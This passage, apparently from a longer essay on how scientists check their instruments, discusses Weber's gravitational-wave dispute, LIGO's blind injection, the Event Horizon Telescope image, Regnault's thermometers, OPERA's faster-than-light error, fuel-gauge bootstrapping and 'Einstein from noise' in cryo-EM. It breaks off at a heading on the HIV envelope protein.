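The makers of the grid knew which letters to expect, but when the physicist Joseph Weber built an instrument to detect gravitational waves at the University of Maryland in the 1960s, nobody had ever detected one. Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that accelerating masses give off these waves, which very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. Weber hung large aluminium bars in vacuum chambers, protected them from vibration, and attached crystals that turned a bar's ringing into a voltage. Because heat makes such bars vibrate all the time, he looked for sudden changes that appeared at the same time in two bars, one in Maryland and one near Chicago.

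In 1969 Joseph Weber announced that he had found gravitational waves. He claimed to detect up to seven a day, according to Levine's *Early Gravity-Wave Detection Experiments, 1960-1975* (2004). The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin writes in Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* that this was about a thousand times the rate that calculations from Einstein's theory allowed. Six other experiments looked for the waves and found none.

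The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the physicists during the dispute and concluded that they faced a circular problem. They needed a good detector to find out whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, but they could not tell whether a detector was good without knowing whether it should detect waves. Collins called this the *experimenters' regress*. He contrasted it with the case of a physicist who had great trouble building a copy of a laser. Nobody disagreed about when the laser worked, because a working one could vaporise concrete.

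Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* lists some of the reasons physicists gave Collins for believing one experiment over another, including the experimenter's personality, his nationality and the prestige of his university. Collins took this to show that physicists had no scientific criteria left for choosing between the experiments. Feiten objects that people can use bad criteria even when good ones are available. That is surely right, so the question is whether any good criteria were available.

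#### Pulses of known strength

Weber's critics gave their bars small electrical pulses of known energy and checked whether the detector registered them. *Absence of gravity wave signals in a bar at 1695 Hz* (1973) reports James Levine and Richard Garwin's test of a 118-kilogram bar at IBM. It states energies as temperatures, as is common in this field. When the bar received test pulses of 600 kelvin, the detector registered 60% of them above a threshold of 537 kelvin. In nine days of observation, it registered at most one pulse above that threshold. If waves had delivered seven 600-kelvin pulses a day, it should have registered about 38.

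Weber replied that the IBM bar had only a tenth the mass of his smallest working detector. This was a fair objection, because a lighter bar absorbs less energy from the same wave. In a later letter to Physics Today, Garwin cited a month of negative data from a 480-kilogram bar.

Tyson described a more convincing test in *Detection of Gravitational Radiation*. Tyson's group compared the record of Bell Laboratories' 3.6-tonne bar with that of a bar at the University of Rochester. They artificially set both bars ringing 90 times in 16 days, always starting the second bar two seconds after the first. Then they counted how often the two records showed jumps with no delay between them, with a delay of a tenth of a second, and so on. The artificial pulses produced a peak ten standard deviations high at a delay of two seconds. Gravitational waves should have produced a peak at zero delay, but there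 was none. The same counts therefore showed that the pair of detectors could find pulses and that it had found no gravitational waves.

But Tyson acknowledged that his analysis and Weber's were sensitive to different things. Tyson, like most other groups, used a *linear* method, which looked for a more or less sudden change in a bar's vibration. Weber's *nonlinear* method squared the rate of change, so it also responded to very brief disturbances. The linear method did better on the artificial pulses. Weber accepted this, but he concluded that real gravitational waves must be longer than the pulses, because his own method was finding so many waves. He was using the disputed detections to decide what a fair test would be, as Collins's regress would lead one to expect.

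He also suggested that a passing wave might release energy already stored in the metal, which would make a bar far more sensitive than the usual theory implied. Franklin describes how Ronald Drever's group tested this. For two months they gave their detector pulses too weak to register, and none became detectable. They also applied series of five equal pulses, reasoning that the first should release most of any stored energy and so look largest. All five looked the same. This is good evidence against stored energy that any pulse can release, though a defender of the idea could still have said that only gravitational waves release it.

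#### Data with no waves in them

In another kind of known case, the correct result was to find nothing. Garwin listed several examples in his December 1974 letter in Physics Today, *Detection of gravity waves challenged*.

One such test happened by accident. Weber had reported that his Maryland bar and the Rochester bar showed more simultaneous jumps than chance would explain, by 2.6 standard deviations. One group's clock turned out to be on Eastern Daylight Time and the other's on Greenwich Mean Time, so the jumps he had matched were four hours apart and no wave could have caused both.

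Levine deliberately produced another case. He generated two streams of random numbers, divided them into 40 segments, and treated them as the records of two detectors. He allowed three thresholds for what counted as a jump in each stream, which gave nine combinations, and in each segment he kept the combination with the most simultaneous jumps. This produced 258 more coincidences than the 1,811 expected by chance. The standard deviation was 42, so the excess was about six standard deviations, even though the data contained no signal. The excess is large because the small gains from choosing all go in the same direction, while chance fluctuations partly cancel. If choosing adds about one standard deviation to each segment's count, it raises the total by √40, or about 6.3, of the total's standard deviations.

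Levine's simulation shows what selection could do, but not that Weber selected his data in this way, which he denied. In 1976 Weber published results at a range of thresholds, with an excess of between 2 and more than 4 standard deviations. That answers part of the charge, but the results are far from independent, because those at different thresholds come largely from the same jumps.

In a more direct check, David Douglass, who ran the Rochester detector, reanalyzed Weber's own data and found a programming error in Weber's analysis. If one bar jumped in the first or last tenth of a second of a record, the program matched it with the next jump in the other bar, whenever that occurred. On a tape covering four days, this error had created nearly all the reported coincidences. Weber replied in the same issue that his group had corrected the mistake, that two other laboratories had made larger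 mistakes with the same tape, and that the corrected rate was still eight coincidences a day. He wrote that computing errors had mattered in "the politics but not in the physics" of the experiment.

#### Whether calibration broke the circle

Franklin argues that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim and didn't need a formal rule to do so. The critics' detectors registered pulses of known energy, but Weber's procedure did not, even when the critics used it. The critics exchanged data and programs to check one another's work. They also ran Weber's nonlinear procedure on their own data and searched specifically for long pulses, but found nothing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin adds that the case is unusual, because in most experiments there is no reason to doubt that the test signal resembles the real one. Whether Weber's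 procedure missed test pulses remains in dispute, since Weber wrote in 1977 that his group's analysis did detect false signals they had put into the data.

Collins's answer to Franklin is that calibration works only if people agree that the test signal is enough like the real one. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins argues that Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept the electrical pulses, because they push on one end of a bar while a gravitational wave acts on all of it. One physicist raised this objection and tried to calibrate his bar with the changing gravity of a small rotating bar. But Weber could have rejected that test too, because the pull of a nearby mass is different from a wave that has travelled across space. Collins doesn't think the critics were irrational, but he does think the pulses ended the argument by limiting which interpretations people were prepared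 to consider.

Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, also gives Garwin much of the credit. A physicist who detected no waves could always wonder whether they were absent or the experiment was poor. Garwin was the first to say in print, without qualification, that Weber was wrong, and others then did the same.

Collins seems right that a test signal alone can't prove that it resembles the real thing. But his argument is much weaker against the tests on data with no waves in them. We can know that two records made four hours apart contain no simultaneous signal without knowing what a gravitational wave looks like or whether any exist. The same is true of random numbers. Such tests can't show that a detector would find a wave, but they can show that a procedure finds coincidences when there are none. Weber's claim to have detected waves depended on his procedure not doing that.

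Physicists can judge a detector by more than its final result, though the regress makes it sound as if they can't. Potters, in *Perspectivism and the epistemology of experimentation*, describes Michela Massimi's example of J. J. Thomson, who discovered the electron. Thomson used an electrometer, which measures electric charge. To decide whether it worked, he had to check the wiring and calibrate it separately, rather than rely on what it showed about his rays. Potters also discusses Uljana Feest, who thinks that Franklin and Collins both expect experiments to settle too much. When scientists disagree about what would count as a proper test, they can still uncover hidden assumptions through the dispute and then test them one by one. This fits the later stages of the Weber affair rather well. Weber's suggestions about long pulses and stored energy didn't save his result, but each led to a new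 experiment.

Franklin and Collins wrote about the dispute together in 2016. They still disagreed strongly about method and how to interpret the episode, but they thought they no longer disagreed about deep principles of knowledge. Both accepted that the way scientists come to accept a result has a social component.

### A secret signal in LIGO

LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves in 2015, uses lasers to compare the lengths of two four-kilometre arms at right angles at each of its sites, in Washington State and Louisiana. According to LIGO (2024), calibration is how physicists decode the wave from the detector's output. They need it to measure the wave's height and timing accurately, and they use these to work out the masses of the colliding objects and how far away they are.

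The collaboration also tested its own members. A few people had authority to move the mirrors secretly so that the output would look as if a wave had passed. Everyone else knew that this might happen, but not when. On 16 September 2010 the software flagged a strong signal within minutes of its arrival. It seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major, so people called it the Big Dog. The teams spent about six months analysing it and drafted a paper announcing a discovery. They estimated that noise would produce such a strong coincidence only about once in 7,000 years. In March 2011 the leaders opened a sealed envelope and revealed that the signal was fake.

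The 7,000-year figure came from a method much like the counts at different delays in Weber's time. The analysts shifted one site's record by more time than a wave could take to travel between the sites, then counted the coincidences that remained, all of which had to be accidents. By repeating this with many different shifts, they could get thousands of years' worth of accidents from a few months of data.

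Unlike Weber's critics with their pulses, the analysts in 2010 didn't know the answer, so the exercise tested their judgment as well as the equipment, including whether they would explain away a real signal or get carried away by it. It could not show how often they would succeed, because one success in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a detection rate as low as 5%. The collaboration measured that rate separately by adding large numbers of simulated signals to the data. Because the signal was there, the exercise also did not test whether the analysts would have been misled by convincing noise.

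The exercise also could not answer Collins's question about resemblance. The fake signal pushed on the mirrors, whereas a gravitational wave changes the distance between them, and the physicists relied on theory alone to conclude that the two would look the same in the output. A partial test came in August 2017, when LIGO and the European detector Virgo picked up waves from two colliding neutron stars. Telescopes then found the explosion in a galaxy about 130 million light years away. Physicists had worked out about the same distance from the waves alone. Their margin of error was wide, from roughly 85 to 155 million light years, but astronomers knew the distance to the galaxy without using gravitational waves.

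### Discs, rings and the Event Horizon Telescope

In April 2019 the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration published the first image of a black hole's surroundings. The black hole is in the galaxy M87, and the image shows a bright ring about 42 microarcseconds across (a microarcsecond is one 3.6-billionth of a degree). The telescope is a group of radio dishes around the world. Each pair of dishes measures one component of the image, and pairs that are further apart measure finer detail. Because there were only a few dishes, most of the components were missing, and many different images would have fitted the data. Software had to fill the gaps using assumptions, such as that the image is fairly smooth.

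The shape was not obvious from the measurements. The signal almost vanished for pairs of dishes about 3.4 billion wavelengths apart. A thin ring 46 microarcseconds across would have that effect, but so would a uniform disc 74 microarcseconds across with no hole.

The collaboration first divided its imaging experts into four teams, which worked for seven weeks without contact. Two used a traditional method and two used newer ones. When they compared their images in July 2018, all four images showed a ring of about 40 microarcseconds that was brighter in the south. The separation kept the teams from copying each other. But a fault in their shared data could have misled them all, and they all knew that theorists expected a ring.

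The researchers next simulated what the dishes would have recorded from a ring, a crescent, a disc without a hole and a pair of blobs, including realistic noise and equipment faults. They chose shapes whose data looked similar to the real data from M87. They then ran three imaging programs on the simulated data with many different settings, and kept only the settings that recovered the shapes well and also fitted the real data. This left 30 of 1,008 settings for one program, 1,572 of 37,500 for another and 529 of 10,800 for the third.

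Settings chosen for reproducing rings might produce a ring from any data. To guard against this, the researchers also chose settings using only three of the shapes and tried them on the fourth. The disc still came out as a disc when it was the shape left out. This is the most persuasive of the tests, because a bias toward rings was likely to show up as a hole in the disc.

Makoto Miyoshi, Yoshiaki Kato and Junichiro Makino nevertheless argued in 2022 that the ring was an artifact. Their own analysis of the public data produced a bright core and a jet. They pointed out that the array had hardly any pairs of dishes sensitive to detail of about 40 microarcseconds, the size of the ring. They attributed the ring to this gap combined with the narrow field of view that the collaboration had allowed. They also reported getting a ring from simulated data of a single point of light. In their view,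 the collaboration had tested whether its programs could recover a shape present in the data, but had not checked carefully enough what the programs would produce from noise.

This is the right kind of objection, since Levine had used random numbers to expose the same sort of weakness. The collaboration replied that the new analysis misunderstood the data and the methods, and that several independent groups had found the ring in the same public data. The test on the disc is also evidence against the idea that the programs turn everything into a ring, though it cannot rule out some other shape that nobody thought to simulate.

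New observations are better evidence than further analysis of the old ones. In 2024 the collaboration published an image from data taken in 2018, after a dish in Greenland had joined the array. The ring was the same size, and its brightest part had moved by about 30 degrees. The matching size makes it unlikely that a gap in the old array produced the ring, but the two images are not fully independent, because most of the dishes were the same and the programs were similar. There is still no test like the one on the Lateran inscription, because no other instrument can show an object in the sky in such fine detail at this wavelength.

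## Consistency of an instrument's own results

When a new instrument's results cannot be checked against another method or a known object, its users can still check whether those results are consistent. They can repeat a reading on one device, have different people use it, or compare several copies of it, and each of these checks exposes different errors.

Suppose a chemist weighs the same coin a hundred times on one balance. If draughts disturb the balance, the readings will scatter, and if a spring is weakening, the later readings will drift away from the earlier ones. Averaging reduces the scatter but not an error that is the same every time. If single readings have a standard deviation of 0.1 grams, the average of a hundred has a standard error of 0.01 grams. But if the balance always reads 0.2 grams too high, the average will also be about 0.2 grams too high, which is 20 standard errors.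 Weinberg's 95% device, which always repeats the same errors, is an extreme case of this.

Checking whether users agree exposes errors in how they operate an instrument and read its output. Two chemists may get different weights because one looks at the pointer from the left and the other from the right. These errors can be large when reading the output takes judgment. The philosopher William Bechtel, in *The Epistemology of Evidence in Cognitive Neuroscience*, mentions that researchers have placed Broca's area, a part of the brain involved in speech, so differently that the locations they give sometimes don't overlap. Training reduces such differences. Without it, a novice may not recognise a neuron under a microscope. But people who trained together may agree because they learned the same mistake.

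Comparing copies of a device reveals faults in a single copy, such as a bent pointer or a scratched lens, but not design errors that all the copies share, such as when every camera of the same make gives people red pupils.

### Early pictures of cells

Bechtel (1995), in *Deciding on the Data*, studied how biologists decided whether the first electron microscope pictures of cells showed real structures or artifacts. The biologists had to treat cells harshly to prepare them for the microscope, and they did not understand the effects well. Bechtel found that they judged a technique mainly by whether it gave definite and repeatable results, whether these agreed with the results of other techniques, and whether they fitted theories that biologists already found plausible.

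Bechtel suspects that agreement with established techniques is less central to evaluating a new one than discussions of scientific method often suggest, because researchers want a new technique mainly for what the old ones can't show. They have nothing to compare it with there, so they have to start by asking whether it produces a definite pattern at all. He adds that researchers often modify a new technique until its results match those of an older one. This is a reasonable way to calibrate it, but the match is then partly a result of their modifications.

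Researchers also usually have to rely on a technique before they understand how it works. Camillo Golgi's silver stain colours only a few of the neurons in a sample, which makes single neurons easy to see. Bechtel notes that anatomists relied on it for a century without anyone knowing why it coloured those few.

In 1945, Keith Porter, Albert Claude and Ernest Fullam published electron micrographs in which the endoplasmic reticulum, a network of membranes inside cells, appeared as a fine lacework. According to the Marine Biological Laboratory's *Resolving the Inside of Cells*, the light microscope could not resolve this structure, so biologists could not check the same cells with it, but they could see whether the lacework kept appearing in other cells and other laboratories.

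A different technique later provided support. Claude had broken cells open and spun the contents in a centrifuge, which separated out tiny RNA-rich particles that he called microsomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Cell Biology* (2019) describes how Porter then photographed both the separated particles and thin slices of tissue, which linked the microsomes to the endoplasmic reticulum. This let biologists connect a shape in a picture with a chemical substance.

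The fixative, the chemical that preserves the cell, could make proteins clump into structures that had not been there before. *Ribosomes or the particles of Palade* recounts that when George Palade noticed small particles on the membranes and loose in the cell, he checked that they also appeared with a second fixative. This was a better test than taking more pictures with the first fixative, though it would have missed clumps that both fixatives produced. Palade also found that the particles were especially abundant in embryonic, fast-growing and glandular cells, which make a lot of protein. Some biologists already suspected that RNA had something to do with making protein. The particles, now called ribosomes, are where cells build their proteins.

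Whether a pattern is definite or messy does not always show whether it reflects a real structure or an artifact. Before Paul Broca's work on speech in the 1860s, the physician Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud argued that speech depends on the front of the brain. Other doctors reported patients with frontal damage who spoke normally, and patients who had lost their speech without frontal damage. According to Bechtel, they dismissed his claim because they saw no reliable pattern. Broca's cases later showed that Bouillaud had been partly right, even though the exceptions were real.

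### Regnault's thermometers

Thermometers filled with different liquids disagree even when they are all calibrated to read 0°C in melting ice and 100°C in boiling water. When a mercury thermometer reads 50°C, an alcohol thermometer reads 44°C and a water thermometer reads 26°C, according to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same name. To find out which liquid expands evenly as it gets hotter, physicists would have had to compare its expansion with the true temperature, which they could measure only with a thermometer.

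In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tested thermometers by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating how warm the mixture should be. He used a scale on which water boils at 80. Where he calculated 40, a mercury thermometer read 38.6 and an alcohol thermometer 33.7, so he chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. John Dalton, who held a different theory of heat, rejected that assumption, and neither of them could prove his case without a thermometer that the other would accept.

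The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, set a more modest test that did not depend on a theory of heat. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another. Chang calls this *comparability*. Regnault compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass, and used an air thermometer alongside them. An air thermometer measures temperature by the pressure of air kept at a nearly constant volume. Some of the readings, in degrees Celsius, were:

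| Thermometer | First reading | Second reading | Third reading | Fourth reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 150 | 200 | 250 | 350 |
| Mercury in crystal | 150.40 | 201.25 | 253.00 | 360.50 |
| Mercury in ordinary glass | 149.80 | 199.70 | 250.05 | 354.00 |
| Mercury in green glass | 150.30 | 200.80 | 251.85 | – |
| Mercury in Swedish glass | 150.15 | 200.50 | 251.44 | – |

All the mercury thermometers agreed at 100°C, but at the highest temperature two of them differed by 6.5 degrees because the glass bulb expands as well as the mercury, and different kinds of glass expand differently. Someone who had only a crystal-glass thermometer could have repeatedly obtained the same reading of 360.50°C without suspecting a problem.

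Regnault then compared two air thermometers filled to different densities. As he heated them, the pressure in one rose from 763 to 1,697 millimetres of mercury, and in the other from 583 to 1,297. The final readings corresponded to temperatures of 339.68 and 339.39 degrees. This difference of 0.29 degrees was the largest in the series, and at some lower temperatures the two differed by only a few hundredths of a degree. Regnault decided to use only the air thermometer above 100°C.

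Regnault had good reason to drop mercury, but his case for air was weaker. His test depends on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property cannot have two values in the same situation. Disagreement between two thermometers shows that at least one is wrong, but both may be wrong even when they agree. The test also could not have settled which of two types of thermometer to use if each had been consistent with itself but not with the other. Regnault did find that a thermometer filled with an acidic sulphur gas read almost 3 degrees lower than an air thermometer at about 320°C, so he could not say that all gases give the same answer. Granados Mateo points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that one can always imagine something else to vary, so Regnault had to judge when he had varied enough.

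#### Using a rough standard to build a better one

Regnault's air thermometer included mercury thermometers to measure the temperature of the air in thin connecting tubes outside the heated bulb. He needed this temperature to calculate the result, so he was relying on a type of instrument he would later reject. Chang defends this, arguing that the tubes held little air and that mercury thermometers agree well enough at low temperatures. A serious error from this source could also have shown up as disagreement between the final readings.

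Chang calls this way of making progress *epistemic iteration*, in which people create successive stages of knowledge, each building on the one before, to serve their aims better. The NYU notes on this part of the book give an example from Daniel Fahrenheit, who wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids. The vessel warmed or cooled the mixture unless it started at the mixture's temperature, which was what he was trying to find out. Chang suggests starting with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, bringing the vessel to the measured temperature, and repeating.

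Suppose the cold fluid is at 0°C and needs three units of heat to warm by one degree. The hot fluid is at 100°C, and it and the vessel each need one unit. Without the vessel, the mixture would settle at 100/4, or 25°C. With the vessel at 50°C, it settles at (100 + 50)/5, or 30°C. If each new attempt starts with the vessel at the previous result, the mixture settles at 26°C, then 25.2°C, then 25.04°C. The vessel's first starting temperature was 25 degrees too high, and each round removes four-fifths of the remaining error. But the procedure corrects only the error due to the vessel. If the thermometer reads a degree too high throughout, the results will settle close to 26°C.

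Chang distinguishes iteration that only extends or refines a system from iteration that corrects it. He compares correction to seeing the scratches on his glasses while wearing them. People's sense of warmth gave them their first reason to trust devices that respond to heat, and they later learned from these devices that this sense is often wrong.

In 1837, Claude Pouillet set out to extend temperature measurement to the point where mercury freezes. He used a thermocouple, which turns a temperature difference into an electric current, after checking it against an air thermometer. The thermocouple put mercury's freezing point at −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that. The modern value is −38.8°C, so his instruments agreed more closely with one another than with the correct value.

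Regnault's choice held up better. James Joule and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, compared Regnault's air thermometers with a temperature scale that Thomson had derived from the theory of heat and work. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* reports that the two agreed in practice. Physicists could make this comparison only after years of using thermometers that nobody could fully justify.

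### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

The OPERA experiment passed many more consistency checks than most instruments do, but its result was still wrong. Its detector lay under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, 730 kilometres from CERN, the laboratory near Geneva that produced the neutrinos. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) quotes OPERA's result that the neutrinos arrived 57.8 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.8 nanoseconds and a systematic one of about 6 to 8. Physics World's *Doubts grow over superluminal neutrino result* gives the significance as six sigma, or a one-in-a-billion chance of a fluke.

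The OPERA team had recorded more than 15,000 neutrinos, but CERN produced them with bursts of protons that lasted 10,500 nanoseconds. The team therefore could not tell when a particular neutrino had set off, and had to compare the overall pattern of arrivals with the shape of the bursts. To test this method, CERN sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long in the autumn of 2011, and the 20 neutrinos that OPERA recorded from them also arrived early. On 18 November, CERN stated that the test "confirms the accuracy of OPERA's timing measurement", but it also called for independent measurements (*OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, 2011).

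The physicist Matt Strassler concluded only that the data analysis was probably sound and an intermittent fault was unlikely, since the two runs agreed. But both runs relied on the same clock, and the team didn't start checking the timing equipment until December.

The corrected 2012 version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) describes a timing error that the team found by repeating an old calibration. A GPS receiver on the surface sent a timing pulse every millisecond down 8.3 kilometres of optical fibre to OPERA's master clock. In 2006 the team had measured the pulse's travel time by sending signals in both directions. When they repeated the measurement in December 2011, the delay was 73 nanoseconds longer. By mid-February they had traced the difference to a badly connected optical cable. Less light reached the electronics,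 which took longer to register each pulse. This made the clock run late, so every neutrino seemed 73 nanoseconds early. After they reconnected the cable, the delay was within 2 nanoseconds of its 2006 value.

The clock's oscillator also ran fast, by 0.124 parts per million. This error grew to as much as 74 nanoseconds over each 0.6-second cycle before the clock was reset. It made neutrinos seem late, which hid part of the first fault's effect. The team discovered the clock error by feeding in artificial signals exactly a millisecond apart, which the system recorded as 0.124 nanoseconds too far apart, and confirmed it with an atomic clock.

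To find out when the cable problem had started, physicists from OPERA and the neighbouring LVD experiment used cosmic-ray particles that had flown almost horizontally through both detectors, which are 160 metres apart. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012) analysed 306 of these particles in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*. The average time difference between the two detectors jumped by about 73 nanoseconds around August 2008 and fell back after December 2011. In between, it was 669 nanoseconds in late 2008 and in 2009, 670 in 2010 and 667 in 2011. The loose cable gave almost exactly the same error for more than three years, rather than the erratic results people tend to expect from such a fault.

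Repeating the measurement could not have exposed OPERA's timing error. The OPERA team compared neutrinos that arrived by day and by night, in different seasons, and from weak and strong bursts, and found no significant differences, but a constant delay cancels out of all these comparisons. The ICARUS experiment, also at Gran Sasso, made a much smaller but far more useful measurement. It timed seven neutrinos, which on average arrived within 0.3 nanoseconds of the time expected for light, with uncertainties of 4.9 and 9.0 nanoseconds. ICARUS shared OPERA's beam and GPS link to CERN, but it had its own connection to the surface and its own underground electronics, and the faults were in OPERA's equivalents of these.

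After the OPERA team corrected for both faults, the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early, with statistical and systematic uncertainties of 7 to 8 nanoseconds each, so the result was compatible with travel at the speed of light. On Bechtel's account, the original result was highly repeatable but fit accepted theory very badly. Physicists who doubted it on theoretical grounds were right, although they could not yet say what had gone wrong.

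### A gauge that checks itself

OPERA's second run could at least have disagreed with the first. In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a check that no instrument can fail. Titelbaum sets out the argument, in which a driver called Roxanne has a reliable fuel gauge but no evidence that it is reliable.

Roxanne looks at the gauge on a tank, sees that it reads "full", and believes that the tank is full. According to *reliabilism*, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and the believer has no reason to doubt it. Her eyes and the gauge are both reliable, so her beliefs about the reading and the tank are both justified. From these she deduces that the gauge was right this time. She does the same on many other days, notes that the gauge has been right every time, and concludes by induction that it is reliable. Each step looks acceptable, but she has never checked the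 tank. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *bootstrapping*.

Cohen argues in *Bootstrapping* that reliabilism shares this problem with any view on which people can be justified in trusting their colour vision without any reason to think it reliable, since they could "test" it in the same way.

Roxanne compared the gauge with beliefs she got from it, so she was certain to find ten matches in ten days even if the needle was stuck. If she began by thinking that the gauge had a 0.5 chance of being reliable, the matches should not change her estimate. Suppose she had instead checked the gauge against a dipstick, and that an unreliable gauge would show one of four levels at random. An unreliable gauge would then match the dipstick ten times in a row only about once in a million attempts, so ten matches would be excellent evidence that the gauge was reliable.

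One response listed in *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) is that Roxanne cannot learn about the tank from the gauge unless she already knows that the gauge is reliable. This stops the argument at the first reading, but if every source needs such prior support, people seem unable to learn anything from their first source. The same difficulty arises with the ophthalmologist whose own eyes nobody has tested.

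Other philosophers allow Roxanne to believe that the tank is full but object to the induction. A procedure can't support the claim that a gauge is reliable if it would have given the same favourable result whatever the gauge was like. This seems right, but a reliabilist still has to explain why the induction fails when each of the beliefs it starts from is justified. Reliabilists can instead say that a source justifies a person's beliefs only if she has tested it properly against her other sources. Those sources then need testing too, and eventually some of them will have to support one another. Chang would probably not object, because he thinks scientists always start from standards they may later have to correct. Some philosophers accept bootstrapping because they think every way of ruling it out leads to scepticism.

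For people who use instruments, the objection to the induction is the most helpful, because it leads them to ask of any check whether the result would have been different if the instrument had been wrong. Regnault's comparison of different kinds of glass passes this test for errors due to the glass. OPERA's second run passes it for errors in the analysis, but not for a delay in the clock. The next time Roxanne fills up, she could make a check that passes by comparing the litres on the pump with the change on her gauge.

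## Outputs that show when the instrument is failing

When the wire to a fuel gauge breaks, the needle may drop to "empty" or stay where it was. A driver who sees "empty" just after filling the tank knows that something is wrong. If the needle stays at "full", she may not find out until the engine stops. Weinberg's idea of detectable margins is based on this difference. An instrument whose failures are easy to notice can be much more trustworthy than one that is right just as often but fails unnoticed.

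Suppose devices A and B each take 100 readings and get 90 right. A gives no warning when it is wrong, so any of its readings could be one of the 10 errors. B flags 15 of its readings as doubtful, and nine of its 10 errors are among them, which leaves only one error in the other 85 readings.

If each owner can check 15 readings by a slow but perfect method, B's owner checks the flagged ones and is left with about one error in 100 readings. A's owner doesn't know which readings to check, so if he picks 15 at random, he will probably find one or two errors and miss the other eight or nine. The gap is even wider when a conclusion depends on several readings. If errors are independent, ten readings from A are all correct only 35% of the time, compared with 89% for ten unflagged readings from B.

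All this assumes that the flags are informative. If B flagged readings at random, a tenth of the unflagged ones would still be wrong, and its owner would probably be worse off than A's because she would have stopped looking for errors among them. The figures of 40% and 98.8% can only come from testing B on samples whose contents are already known. Even then, they may not hold for a fault that never came up in the tests, since a warning light that responds to a weak battery won't come on for a bent sensor.

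Many instruments need no separate warning of failure because their output gets noticeably worse. A badly focused photograph is blurred, a radio too far from the transmitter hisses, and people in a dark room notice that they can't see. But some failures leave the output looking normal. Red pupils in a flash photograph are sharp, and OPERA's loose cable produced almost the same error for more than three years. Instruments that search their data for the best match to a pattern are especially vulnerable to this kind of failure, because even pure noise contains a best match.

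### Averaging pictures of frozen molecules

Cryo-electron microscopy, or cryo-EM, is such an instrument. Biologists use it to work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They freeze a thin layer of the molecule in solution so quickly that the water sets like glass, and electrons can pass through it. A strong electron beam would destroy the molecules, so they use a weak one, which makes the resulting pictures, called micrographs, extremely noisy.

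The usual measure of this is the signal-to-noise ratio, which *Validation of 3D EM Reconstructions* (Heymann, 2015) defines as the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise. At a ratio of 0.01, noise typically changes the brightness ten times as much as the molecule does. Averaging 10,000 pictures of the same view shrinks the noise by a factor of 100 and leaves the signal unchanged, so the signal is then ten times as large as the noise.

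The molecules lie in the ice at unknown positions and angles. A program first cuts out small images that each seem to contain one molecule, a step called *particle picking*. It then aligns each image with a reference, which is a rough three-dimensional map of the molecule, by computing how the reference would look from many directions and shifting and turning the image until it best fits one of these views. A common measure of fit is *cross-correlation*, which multiplies the brightness of each pixel in the image by that of the matching pixel in the reference view and adds up the products. The program combines the aligned images into a new map, uses that as the next reference, and repeats this many times.

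*Emerging Themes in CryoEM* explains that the method assumes all the molecules are identical, so that every image is a flattened view of the same shape from some direction. Many molecules are flexible, so this assumption is often false, but the resulting error tends to be visible. If one arm of a protein moves, the average is blurred there, and biologists can see that they don't know the arm's exact shape. An error in aligning the images can be much harder to see.

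### Einstein from noise

In a demonstration published in 2009, Shatsky and colleagues aligned 1,000 images of pure white noise with a photograph of Albert Einstein and averaged them. The average, which *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM* reproduces, was a recognisable picture of Einstein.

The face comes from the choice of alignment. Suppose the computer tries each noise image in 100 positions, and its match with the photograph in any one position is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Matches in a fixed position would average about 0, but the computer uses the best of the 100, which averages about 2.5. The match between the averaged image and the photograph is the average of the separate matches, so after 1,000 images it is still about 2.5, while the match with an unrelated pattern has shrunk to around 0.03. The average keeps the slight resemblance to Einstein that the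 computer selected in each image, while the rest of the noise mostly cancels.

Any image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). The phases largely determine the edges and outlines in a picture. *Einstein from Noise* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2024) proves that if the noise is white and Gaussian, the phases of the averaged image converge to those of the template as more images are averaged. The magnitudes need not converge to the template's, so the average may have Einstein's outlines without his exact shading. If the number of pixels also grows, however, the average approaches a scaled copy of the whole template. For other kinds of noise, the phases may not converge, but the average is still positively correlated with the template.

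The mean squared error in the phases falls in proportion to 1/*M*, where *M* is the number of noise images. With a hundred times as many images, the typical error is a tenth as large. More data therefore makes the false picture clearer, whereas researchers normally expect it to expose a chance pattern. If they averaged the noise without aligning it, the result would fade to a blank.

Particle picking can have a similar effect before any alignment. In *Quantification of Model Bias Underlying the Phenomenon of "Einstein from Noise"*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) studied averages of only the noise images that best matched a reference. According to Balanov and colleagues, the study found an abrupt transition in the result that depends on the number of images, the number of pixels and how many images the researcher keeps.

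Later work covers procedures closer to what laboratories do. The earlier proofs covered a single round of refinement that kept only the best alignment. *Expectation-maximization for low-SNR multi-reference alignment* (2025) extends the analysis to repeated rounds with an algorithm that weights all possible alignments by their probability. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (2026) studies a case without images, where a program rotates sets of labelled points to fit a reference shape before averaging them. It examines which features come from the reference and which have support in the data, as a biologist would want to know about any map.

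### The HIV envelope protein

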